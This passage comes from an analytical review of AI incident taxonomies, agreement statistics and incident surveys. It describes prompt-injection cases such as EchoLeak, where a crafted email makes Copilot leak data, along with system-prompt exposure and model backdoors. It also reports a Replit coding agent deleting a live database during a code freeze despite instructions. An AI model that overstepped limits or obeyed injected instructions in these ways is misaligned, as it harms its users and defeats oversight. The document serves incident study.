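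Pittaras and McGregor's worked example is Incident 72, the "good morning" case. The reports show that the software was meant to translate, so the coder can record "Translation" as a known goal. The coder then looks up earlier translation incidents to see which methods other coders recorded, and consults people who understand such systems. These steps might suggest a transformer network as a potential method. To find potential causes, the coder then searches for incidents that share both the goal and the method.

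Of the labels on the first 41 coded incidents, 49% were known and 51% potential. On average, each incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes. A researcher who counts causes without checking whether each is marked known or potential would therefore mix facts with informed guesses. Relying on earlier incidents can also create a false pattern in the data, because later coders may copy the first coder's wrong guess about, for example, a translation failure.

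Coders can add new labels as they go, so the scheme can keep up with new technology, but this makes it harder to compare one year with another. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based taxonomy from before the transformer era, while constant revision would break comparisons with older records.

### Which security property failed

For security incidents, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, present a taxonomy that they began by asking twelve experts, in mid-2024, what a useful report should contain. It has separate forms for the vulnerability and the incident, because one weakness can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. The fields are:

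- **Both forms:** an identifier, the reporter and their organisation, the date, links between the incident and the vulnerability, and comments
- **The vulnerability:** the model's type, version and specification; its intended use; the origin of its data, weights and code; the hardware; the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a language model); the attack; and whether the attack targeted only the model
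- **The incident:** whether it happened in a physical setting, the stage of the system's life, the actual use, who had access to what, the security and fail-safe measures, and any evidence of an attacker's intent
- **The consequences:** the rules broken, the harm, the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether other systems may be affected

This taxonomy suits events that involve both safety and security. For the false car update, a coder would record the injury, the loss of integrity that led to it, and the weakness that let the attacker in. With a harm taxonomy alone, the coder would record only the injury.

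The taxonomy's detail is also a drawback. Early users found it bureaucratic because it calls for information that a reporter may not know or want to share. Few news stories would mention the system prompt or where the model's weights came from. Bieringer and colleagues therefore accept that organisations may use only some of the fields. ETSI, a European standards body, has chosen the taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard. The taxonomy does not yet cover AI agents or the use of AI to attack people, so it does not cover the voice-cloning scam.

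### The Agent Incident Registry

An agent can do more damage if it has powerful tools and broad permissions, so a useful record of an agent incident needs to describe both. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a link to a source and a quotation from it. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

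The registry's main fields are:

- how the event became public: an attack in the wild, a responsible disclosure by someone who found a weakness, a research demonstration, or a safety failure with no attacker
- whether a real party suffered harm
- the AI's role: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or someone merely elicited a response
- the agent's autonomy, on a four-step scale from assistant to fully autonomous
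- the type of AI, the part of the system involved, the trigger and any guardrails

Curators must enter "unknown" if the source doesn't support a value. How the safety controls performed is unknown in 390 of the 487 records. The level of tool access is unknown in all of them, though tool access is one of the facts that would best explain how an agent came to do damage.

Curators also map records to a list of ten security risks for agents from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The list includes goal hijacking, in which an attacker's text redirects the agent, tool misuse, abuse of privileges, poisoned memory and "rogue agents" that act outside their authorised scope. All 451 records within the list's scope have at least one risk code, and 350 have several. The 36 records outside its scope are mostly perception and planning failures in systems that don't use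 generative AI. Automatic rules alone assigned the codes for 175 records. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank risks.

Of the 487 events, 184 (38%) caused real harm, but this share depends heavily on how events became public. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and safety failures, but in only 5 of the 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the overall share will fall even if agents are no safer.

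Harm rates by level of autonomy also depend on how the incidents were disclosed. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for assistants. Most of the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure routes, the figures were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants. Some of the groups used in this adjustment contain only one or two records, so the result doesn't establish that autonomy makes no difference.

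In the registry, 92 records involve no attacker and 87 of these describe real harm, which may be the most useful finding. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent retrieves. A company that used only these tests would learn nothing about failures that happen without an attack.

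### One deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, an online service for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In the table below, the autonomy level and the finding of real harm come from the registry. The other labels are based on each scheme's published wording.

| Scheme | Labels for the deletion | What the labels leave out |
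|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | Tangible harm that has occurred (loss of data) | Why the agent deleted the data |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The instructions and the permissions that made deletion possible |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Writing software (known); language model (known); failure to follow instructions (potential) | Who suffered the loss, and the human decision to give the agent access |
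| AI security incident taxonomy | Loss of integrity and availability, with no attacker | Possibly the whole event, which may not qualify |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted, semi-autonomous, safety failure, real harm | How much was lost and how many people it affected |

The security taxonomy fits least well. Bieringer and colleagues distinguish security incidents by the presence of an attacker and include a field to confirm malicious intent, although their definition of an AI security incident does not mention an attacker. The definition also concerns the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system itself, whereas this agent damaged a database. A count based on this taxonomy could therefore omit the deletion, even though the data were as unavailable as after an attack.

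EchoLeak, an exploit that researchers demonstrated in June 2025, shows the opposite problem. A crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything. This was clearly a security matter, with an attack and a confidentiality failure, but nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry classes it as a demonstrated capability. Bieringer and colleagues' definition also requires harm, which makes EchoLeak a vulnerability rather than an incident. A database that counted both events as "incidents" would combine a real loss with a proof that a loss was possible.

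### How researchers measure agreement

Many of these labels require judgement. To test whether a taxonomy gives consistent results, researchers ask two or more people to code the same incidents independently and then compare their answers. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading. If security incidents are rare, two coders who almost never use the "security" label will usually agree, even if they never apply it to the same incident.

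Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. *A Taxonomy for Cybersecurity Incident Response Influence Factors* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of incidents on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

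Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved a security breach:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 80 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each coder answers "yes" 15% of the time and "no" 85% of the time. By chance, they would both answer "yes" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of cases and both answer "no" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so $p_e = 0.745$. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If the coders had agreed on 45 breaches and 45 other events, with the same ten disagreements, $p_e$ would have been 0.5 and kappa would have been 0.80.

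Researchers often call kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". These bands come from Landis and Koch and are only a convention. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, since two coders may share the same misunderstanding.

Kappa is designed for choices from a fixed list, but coders who use Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy can write their own tags. The team therefore measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two coders share divided by the number of different tags they used in total. If one coder writes "e-mail, theft, fraud" and the other writes "theft, fraud, bank", they share two of four tags and score 0.5. The index doesn't correct for chance, so its values aren't comparable with kappa.

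### How well people agree

Published figures for agreement between raters come from small samples and different tasks. The highest is a kappa of 0.89 in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), where engineers assigned failures of an AI service to one of four causes. They used a detailed rulebook that they had revised after a pilot. The comparison covered only 31 incidents, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

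Causes appear harder than harms to code from public reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. It describes agreement as acceptable for types of harm but only moderate for how systems failed. This difference is plausible because news stories usually describe what happened to the child in more detail than what went wrong in the software.

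Harm can be difficult to code too. When three members of Bieringer's team coded five incidents, their average Jaccard index was 0.71, and they disagreed most about harm. Two of the coders knew much less about classifying harm than the third. The team took this as a sign that coders need guidelines.

The Agent Incident Registry has no figure for how often people labeling its records independently would agree. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first curator's labels. This check can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer would have chosen the same labels without seeing the first set, and Kumar and colleagues rightly don't present it as a measure of agreement.

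### Classification by language models

Language models can code thousands of records quickly, and some researchers now use them for most of the coding. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tested a model on two topics: injuries or damage caused by autonomous vehicles, and self-harm involving chatbots. The model and human raters classified each incident by whether it fully matched the topic's definition. For vehicles, average agreement (kappa) was 0.56 between pairs of humans and 0.69 between the model and a human. For chatbots, the corresponding figures were 0.68 and 0.81.

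The model did less well on parts of the task. When raters judged whether a vehicle incident involved the specified harm, agreement was 0.80 between pairs of humans but only 0.51 between the model and a human. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it covered one run of one model and at most six pairs of human raters per topic. They also suspect that one rater may have seen the model's labels, because that rater's agreement with the model was a perfect 1.0.

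Other comparisons are less favourable to the models. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in incidents with a kappa of 0.76 against the researchers' consensus, which is substantial agreement but below the reference level they had set. Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agreement with human coders was about 0.55 on the Jaccard index, and they recommend using such models only to support human coders.

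A single average can also hide categories in which the model is usually wrong. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk. People then checked the labels to estimate each category's precision, the share of incidents placed in it that belong there. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads, but 13% for weaknesses in the specialised databases from which language models retrieve text.

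Some of the confusion comes from the taxonomy. The category for exposed hidden instructions had a precision of 31%, partly because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection. A coder who may choose only one category cannot record both the exposure and the injection. Lambros and Wilson checked precision only on records from computer-security databases. They did not check any of the 342 AIAAIC records, which describe harms such as discrimination and the misuse of deepfakes, so the precision figures may not apply to such harms.

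A common safeguard is to have the model classify each incident several times. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used three runs and kept the categories that appeared in at least two. This removes erratic answers but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

The MIT tracker uses a language model to label its whole dataset. The project claims on its website that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it gives no figure and describes the supporting article as forthcoming. It acknowledges that some classifications probably differ from what experts would decide, that the underlying reports vary in quality and that voluntary reporting biases the sample. It advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative and to check them with further analysis. The tracker shows a confidence rating for each classification, but until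 the article appears, outsiders can't tell how often labels with high confidence ratings are wrong.

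## The 2024 survey of 240 safety and security incidents

May and colleagues used labels like these to find out how often AI incidents had endangered people, data or both, and in what circumstances. They presented the survey in summer 2024 at ARES, a conference on the reliability and security of computer systems. It covers incidents from 2014 to 2023, so it does not include the agent break-ins of 2026.

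### From 2,397 entries to 240 incidents

On 2 January 2024 Richard May, the first author, downloaded four databases and merged them in a spreadsheet. The AIAAIC repository had 1,294 entries and the AI Incident Database had 632. Another 423 came from Where in the World is AI?, a collection that arranges incidents by location, and 48 came from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). To stay in the survey, an entry had to meet four conditions:

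- The incident happened between 2014 and 2023.
- The original reports were still available.
- The entry described something that had happened, rather than a concern about what might happen.
- The incident posed a risk to safety, security or both.

These conditions left 648 entries, and removing duplicates cut the number to 442. The team then read these more closely and dropped 202 whose connection to safety or security seemed too slight, leaving 240.

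The last cut removed almost half of the remaining entries. May and colleagues give no rule for how strong the connection had to be, so another team could have ended up with a noticeably different set. Web pages disappear over time, so the second condition, that the reports must still be available, probably removed more old incidents than recent ones, which would make the growth look steeper. The survey does not report how many entries each condition removed.

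The survey draws mostly on one database, AIAAIC, which supplied 183 of the 240 incidents. The AI Incident Database supplied 27, and the other two databases supplied 30 between them. May and colleagues call the four databases independent, but they also report that most entries in the other three appear in AIAAIC too. Duplicates remain a problem for anyone who combines these sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pooled AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, also had to merge records that described the same incident.

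The survey has ten fields for each incident: its identifier, year and domain (such as healthcare); the AI system's name, technology and purpose; and the incident's origin (misbehaviour or misuse), any additional risks, whether the consequences were serious, and the harms. Most of the fields come from AIAAIC, but May and colleagues added the one for serious consequences.

### How topic modelling sorted the incidents

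May also used a computer program to sort the incidents by "working area", such as robotics or computer vision. He used topic modelling, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, without anyone specifying the groups in advance. If many descriptions contain "car", "lane" and "brake", and many others contain "voice", "clone" and "bank", the program should find two topics, which a person can then name.

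The method he chose, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The probability of finding the word $w$ in the text $d$ is:

$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \theta_{d,t}\,\phi_{t,w}$$

Here $k$ is the number of topics, which the researcher chooses. $\theta_{d,t}$ is the share of topic $t$ in text $d$, and $\phi_{t,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ within topic $t$. Suppose a text is 80% about vehicles and 20% about cameras, and "brake" makes up 5% of the words in the vehicle topic and 0.5% in the camera topic. The chance that a given word in the text is "brake" is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.005, or 4.1%. The program starts with rough guesses for $\theta$ and $\phi$ and adjusts them over many rounds until they fit the words in the texts.

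The texts were the incidents' titles and descriptions. May's program removed links and tags, split the text into words and reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "braked" became "brake". It then gave extra weight to words common in one text but rare in the others. He tried between 5 and 20 topics, with 100 to 500 rounds of adjustment. Coherence, which measures how well a topic's leading words belong together, was highest with 12 topics and 200 rounds, at about 0.6.

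May then named the topics by card sorting, which means grouping similar items and then choosing a heading for each group. Five topics covered only eight incidents in total, so he merged them as "other". The remaining seven became the working areas. A few values in the table below were calculated by subtracting other figures from the published totals.

| Working area | Safety only | Security only | Both | Total |
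|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | 76 | 0 | 3 | 79 |
| Generative AI | 12 | 29 | 15 | 56 |
| Computer vision | 1 | 18 | 12 | 31 |
| Robotics | 21 | 0 | 3 | 24 |
| Prediction systems | 17 | 4 | 2 | 23 |
| Monitoring systems | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Automated air vehicles | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 132 | 62 | 46 | 240 |

LDA finds topics from words that occur together, and a title with a short description contains few of them. One published setting could make this worse. May and colleagues set α, the weight each topic gets in a text before any words are counted, to 12, the number of topics. This is like adding 144 imaginary words to each text, spread evenly over the topics. If a description has 40 words and all of them belong to the vehicle topic, the estimated share of that topic is (40 + 12) / (40 + 144), or 28%. With an α of 1/12, a common choice, it would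 be 98%. The vehicle topic still comes first in this example, but a text with a less obvious subject would look like an almost even mixture of all the topics. The published setting may be a mistake for 1/12.

May labelled and checked his topics alone. Other researchers have been more cautious with short texts. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) used BERTopic, a newer method that compares the meanings of texts, so it can match reports that describe the same problem in different words. The researchers treated the groups as exploratory and read 50 randomly chosen reports from each. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), which sorted risks that users had reported, two people reviewed and labelled the topics independently before the whole team agreed on the names.

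These weaknesses have little effect on the survey's main results, because the split between safety and security, the origin of each incident and the seriousness of its consequences all come from the manual coding. The working areas also largely repeat what the manual fields contain. For example, 76 safety incidents fall in the automotive domain and 76 in the automated-vehicle topic. May and colleagues argue that LDA reduced the danger of misclassification, but it did not check the fields that matter most, so it can't have reduced the danger there.

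### Which systems appear most often

Cars are the largest category among the 132 incidents that concern only safety. Tesla's driver-assistance systems account for 50 of them and Cruise's self-driving vehicles for another nine. Healthcare is second, with 14. Deaths were reported in 30 cases and injuries in 26, and regulators investigated 55. The 50 Tesla incidents don't show that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than its rivals', because the survey doesn't account for how many cars used each system or how closely journalists followed each company.

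ChatGPT accounts for 14 of the 62 security incidents, more than any other system, followed by Apple's Face ID with five. Many of the 62 involve facial recognition, which people use to unlock phones and verify identities. The survey lists the harm as unspecified for 38 of them.

The 46 combined incidents, which pose a risk to both safety and security, are harder to characterise. In 25 of them, the system is unnamed in the record. Deepfakes and facial recognition are the most common technologies, and the purpose was fraud in 17 cases.

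The record up to the end of 2023 contains few cases of an attacker taking control of a dangerous machine, as in the false car update, although people who worry about the combination of safety and security often think of this kind of attack. Only three of the combined incidents fall under automated vehicles and three under robotics. May and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold details to avoid economic damage, but the attacks may also have been rare. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for a carmaker deciding how much to spend on security.

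The combined group therefore mostly shows that a system for verifying identity can endanger people if it gives a wrong result, whether through error or deception. This link between security and safety is real but less direct than with a hacked steering system, and it depends on a broad idea of safety that includes threats and extortion.

The survey's abstract and discussion also refer to major violations of confidentiality, integrity, availability and authorisation. None of the ten fields records which security goal failed, and the results do not count such failures. These statements are May and colleagues' interpretation of the incidents, often introduced with "we argue". They are plausible but should not be cited as measured frequencies.

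### The trend to 2023

The yearly totals rise from none in 2014 to 56 in 2023. May and colleagues report nine safety incidents for 2019 in their text, but their totals add up only with ten, so the table uses ten.

| Year | Safety only | Security only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2016 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| 2017 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 17 |
| 2018 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
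| 2019 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |
| 2020 | 17 | 2 | 7 | 26 |
| 2021 | 26 | 4 | 12 | 42 |
| 2022 | 26 | 11 | 8 | 45 |
| 2023 | 19 | 26 | 11 | 56 |

In 2023, security incidents outnumbered safety incidents for the first time, mostly because of generative AI. May and colleagues calculate that generative AI incidents from 2023 make up 27% of the decade's security incidents. That is about 17 of the 26 security incidents recorded that year. Without them, 2023 would have had about nine, slightly fewer than the year before. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, so the jump seems to reflect the arrival of one new technology more than a general decline in AI security.

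Security's lead over safety in 2023 was small, at 26 single-category incidents to 19. If each of those 45 incidents had been equally likely to fall into either group, a gap of seven or more would still occur more than a third of the time. Recoding four incidents from security to safety would reverse the order. The evidence for a change from the previous year is stronger. Security's share of single-category incidents rose from 30% in 2022 (11 of 37) to 58% in 2023 (26 of 45), and chance alone would produce a change that large only once or twice in a hundred times. That probability overstates the evidence a little, because the comparison singles out the most striking pair of years.

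The counts also depend on when editors add incidents to the databases. May downloaded the data two days after the end of 2023, when the editors almost certainly had not finished recording that year's events. The fall in safety incidents from 26 to 19 might be partly due to car crashes they had not yet entered.

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute to a limitation in data collection, not to a real fall in incidents. Their paper, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, also applied LDA to the database's reports, together with a method that groups similar reports. Their results agree with the survey on the main change, a sharp increase in reports on generative AI in 2023, while self-driving cars remained prominent throughout. This support is only partly independent because the survey also used the AI Incident Database.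 Chen and colleagues did the work as students, without peer review, and they warn that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from the database.

May and colleagues expected the number of incidents to keep rising considerably, and the number of *reported* incidents has. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from the Stanford AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These totals include every type of AI incident, so they are not comparable with the survey's 56. They also do not show whether security incidents have continued to outnumber safety incidents since 2023.

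### How often the consequences were serious

Two thirds of the 240 incidents had what May and colleagues call serious consequences. The table shows how this share varies by kind of risk and origin of the incident.

| Risk | Origin | Incidents | Serious consequences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | Misbehaviour | 123 | 89 | 72% |
| Safety only | Misuse | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Security only | Misbehaviour | 31 | 20 | 65% |
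| Security only | Misuse | 31 | 17 | 55% |
| Both | Misbehaviour | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| Both | Misuse | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| All | | 240 | 160 | 67% |

Counting both origins together, 32 of the 46 combined incidents were serious, or 70%, compared with 37 of the 62 security-only incidents, or 60%. It is tempting to conclude that an incident becomes more dangerous when it threatens safety as well as security. To see whether chance could explain the gap, one can divide it by the amount of variation to expect if both groups had the same underlying share. That share would be 69 of 108, or 0.639:

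$$z = \frac{0.696 - 0.597}{\sqrt{0.639 \times 0.361 \times \left(\frac{1}{46} + \frac{1}{62}\right)}} \approx 1.06$$

Researchers conventionally treat a difference as reliable only if the value is at least 1.96. With a value of 1.06, a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if there were no real difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points higher in the security-only group to 28 points higher in the combined group, so the data are compatible with a large difference, no difference, or a small one in the opposite direction. The combined incidents were also no more serious than the safety-only incidents, 69% of which had serious consequences.

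The definition of "serious" also makes the three groups hard to compare. A safety incident is serious if it led to a serious accident, while a security incident is serious if somebody exploited the weakness, so a fatal crash and a stolen photograph can both count. A combined incident can qualify in either way, which alone could produce a higher share of serious incidents in that group. A fair comparison would need one scale of severity for all three groups.

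The survey's comparison of facial-recognition failures has the same problem on a smaller scale. May and colleagues note that serious consequences were somewhat more frequent among the combined cases (five of nine) than among the security-only ones (five of eleven). If a coder had judged one of those five combined cases less severe, the combined group would no longer have had the higher share.

The contrast within the safety group is harder to attribute to chance. Misbehaviour had serious consequences in 89 of 123 cases, but misuse did in only two of nine. May and colleagues suggest that safeguards against misuse may work, or that this sort of misuse may be inherently less harmful. Nine cases are too few to choose between these explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the share of misuse cases with serious consequences runs from about 3% to 60%, and the result also depends on which incidents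 the coder classified as misuse.

### One coder and some difficult labels

May did most of this coding himself and then checked his own classifications. No second person coded the incidents independently, so the survey has no measure of agreement between coders, such as kappa. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the entries varied in detail and terminology and left room for different interpretations, but say they applied strict selection criteria, read all the incidents and associated reports, and validated every classification by hand. These checks would catch careless mistakes, but a second coder would be needed to reveal a consistent habit of reading ambiguous cases in one way.

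The survey labels all 73 of its safety incidents involving assisted or automated driving as misbehaviour, but a coder could reasonably describe a crash like the one in Florida as misuse, or as both. One of the few safety incidents that the survey labels as misuse involves delivery drivers who were forced onto unsafe routes by a navigation algorithm, although the algorithm seems at least as much to blame as any person.

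These choices affect the survey's finding that 93% of safety incidents come from AI systems behaving wrongly. The driving cases make up 73 of the 123 incidents attributed to misbehaviour. If another coder had classified 20 of those driving cases as misuse, the share would have fallen to 78%. Misbehaviour would still be the main origin, but the role of drivers and of the companies that instruct them would look much larger.

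The survey also doesn't consistently follow its rule that only actual incidents count. May and colleagues state that in 25 of the 62 security cases, people detected a weakness but nobody maliciously exploited it. Some of these cases still involved an actual failure, such as Face ID being unable to tell two nearly identical people apart. But the group also includes a vulnerability that someone found in the facial recognition system of the company SenseNets. The survey's third condition should have excluded this case, because it was a weakness that might lead to an incident.

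Even some of the cases counted as exploited are doubtful. One of May and colleagues' examples is a backdoor attack on AI models in mobile apps. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when its input contains a certain trigger. AVID's entry describes a demonstration by Microsoft researchers, who found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, including some for face authentication and financial services. The entry describes no attack on the apps' users, so the survey's "serious consequences" include at least one research demonstration.

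Researchers who looked specifically for attacks on AI systems found few. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 security incidents. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched six incident repositories and found very few cases in which anyone had exploited an AI vulnerability. The survey's numbers are larger partly because it also counts cases in which criminals used AI against people, such as deepfake fraud. Its total of 108 security and combined incidents therefore doesn't measure how often attackers break AI systems.

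### From reported incidents to risk

Nearly all of this evidence reached the databases through the press. According to the AI Incident Database, readers should regard its contents as representative of "public incidents" only. May and colleagues acknowledge that the databases follow media interest and that most journalists do not write with safety and security in mind. They also write that they could not confirm that every incident took place.

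The researchers defend their sample by pointing out that they used the four largest databases, that other researchers have vouched for the quality of the data, and that 240 incidents are enough to reveal broad trends. The size of the sample does reduce the effect of chance, but adding more press reports would not make it more representative, because they would have the same gaps. The researchers also suggest that the variety of reports brings in many perspectives, much as interviewing people interested in AI would. That is a fair argument for using the reports to discover kinds of failure, but interviews with volunteers are not a sound way to estimate how common a failure is.

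In the survey, 67% of the reported incidents were serious, but the share among all AI failures could be much lower. Suppose that AI systems fail 1,000 times in a year and that 100 of these failures have serious consequences. If journalists cover 60 of the serious failures and 30 of the 900 harmless ones, a researcher who works from press reports will find 90 incidents, two thirds of them serious, even though the true share is 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A hospital or a carmaker therefore can't use the survey's 67% to estimate how likely a failure of its own system is to hurt someone.

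May and colleagues sometimes conclude more than their data support. They infer from the pattern of incidents that certain working areas "pose major risks" to safety or security. However, an area can have many recorded incidents because it is dangerous, widely used or interesting to journalists, and a count cannot separate these causes. All three probably contribute to the count for autonomous vehicles.

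The survey supports more modest conclusions quite well. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) argues that reported incidents are reasonable material for testing a list of risks because they reflect real harms, despite the bias in reporting. A company that checks its product against the survey would learn that people have used cloned voices and faces to commit fraud, that identity checks have failed without an attacker, and that driver assistance has been involved in deaths. If the company's own list of dangers leaves out any of these, that list needs revising. Sidhu and colleagues, who cite the survey as an example of large-scale analysis, add that collecting incidents does not reduce risk until somebody learns from them and changes how they work.

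May and colleagues recommend comparing their security incidents with vulnerability records such as the US National Vulnerability Database. This could supply technical details that news stories leave out, though it would not show how often systems fail in use. An easier improvement is already possible because they have published their spreadsheet of all 240 coded incidents. A second team could code the same incidents without seeing the original labels, then measure how well the two sets of labels agree to find out how much of the pattern depends on one person's judgment.

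## What other reviews of incident records found

Several other teams have reviewed incident records, often from the same databases that May and colleagues used, and their results differ widely. Some of the differences may reflect changes in AI, but many arise because each team asked a different question and selected incidents to fit that question.

The first reviews were mostly lists. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compiled early catalogues of AI failures, and Sidhu and colleagues trace MIT's causal taxonomy to a scheme he published in 2016. Later reviews had a narrower focus. Burema and colleagues compared 125 incidents by sector. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) analysed 321 privacy incidents to find out whether AI had created each risk, made an existing one worse or changed little. Of its 12 types of risk, AI created some,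 such as exposure through deepfake pornography, and worsened others, such as surveillance to collect training data.

Reviews since 2025 have looked more closely at what companies do about harm. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared incidents with companies' policies on reporting weaknesses. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied who responds after an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* checked whether companies had told investors about the kind of harm that occurred. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how chatbot failures hurt the businesses that run them. Two reviews from 2026 cover AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified what goes wrong between agents and people, and *The CASE Framework* (2026) sorted failures by the layer of company controls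 they belonged to.

| Review | Question | Source | Selection | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piao and colleagues | Do companies accept reports of the problems that cause incidents? | AI Incident Database, to December 2024 | Incidents linked to AI vendors | 320 of 1,130 incidents | Policies focus on technical flaws, incidents on harmful content |
| Richards and colleagues | Who responds after harm? | AI Incident Database, March 2025 | All incidents, then those with an official response | 962 incidents, 48 with responses | Companies known to be involved often stay silent |
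| Le Jeune and colleagues | How do chatbot failures hurt the deployer? | AI Incident Database, social media, news sites | Published conversations that could harm the deployer | 68 conversations, from over 700 incidents | Almost 90% damaged reputations |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Did companies warn investors? | AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, OECD monitor | Companies with US securities filings before and after the incident | 1,901 of 9,001 incidents | Companies never disclosed the type of risk in half of cases |
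| Wang and colleagues | How do agents fail the people around them? | AIAAIC and AI Incident Database, June 2026 | Actual failures of deployed agents | 695 incidents, from 3,754 records | All 12 types of failure occur at low and high autonomy |
| *The CASE Framework* | Which layer of control does a failure concern? | Mostly the AI Incident Database and accounts by companies and researchers | Documented agent failures | 62 incidents | 37 of the failures date from 2025 |
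| Grosse and colleagues | What attacks have practitioners experienced? | Anonymous reports | AI security incidents | 32 incidents | Cases include reverse-engineered models |

### How companies respond

Three of the reviews suggest that companies seldom respond visibly when their AI causes harm. The AI Incident Database tags a report as a response if an organisation that allegedly developed or deployed the system publicly acknowledges the incident. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database, 5% of its incidents had such a response. *Whose Risks Count?* looked at filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which listed companies must describe risks that matter to investors. Companies reported the incident themselves in 33 of 1,901 cases (1.7%). Of the chatbot failures that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, 69% led to no change in the product. The company patched the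 system in 19% of cases and shut it down in 12%.

These figures don't measure how often companies fix problems. A company's statement gets a tag only if someone submits it to the database, and a filing can leave out an incident too small to matter to investors. Some companies do make changes after an incident. Cruise, for example, recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving vehicles after an accident in October 2023. *Whose Risks Count?* attributes such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

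Richards and colleagues found that many incidents drew few or no formal responses, even when a large technology company was known to have both built and deployed the system. Demand for a response, and for new laws, was greatest after incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes. An unknown developer cannot issue a statement, so strong public demand in these cases doesn't mean that anyone accepted responsibility.

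Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. They compared only 48 incidents, so a few unusual cases could have produced this pattern.

### Incidents and disclosure policies

Many software companies publish a policy on how outsiders can report a security weakness, and some pay for useful reports through a "bug bounty" programme. Piao and colleagues looked for such policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% of the companies offered no way to report a weakness, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. They then linked 320 incidents to 47 of the companies, although the paper's results section gives the figure as 319.

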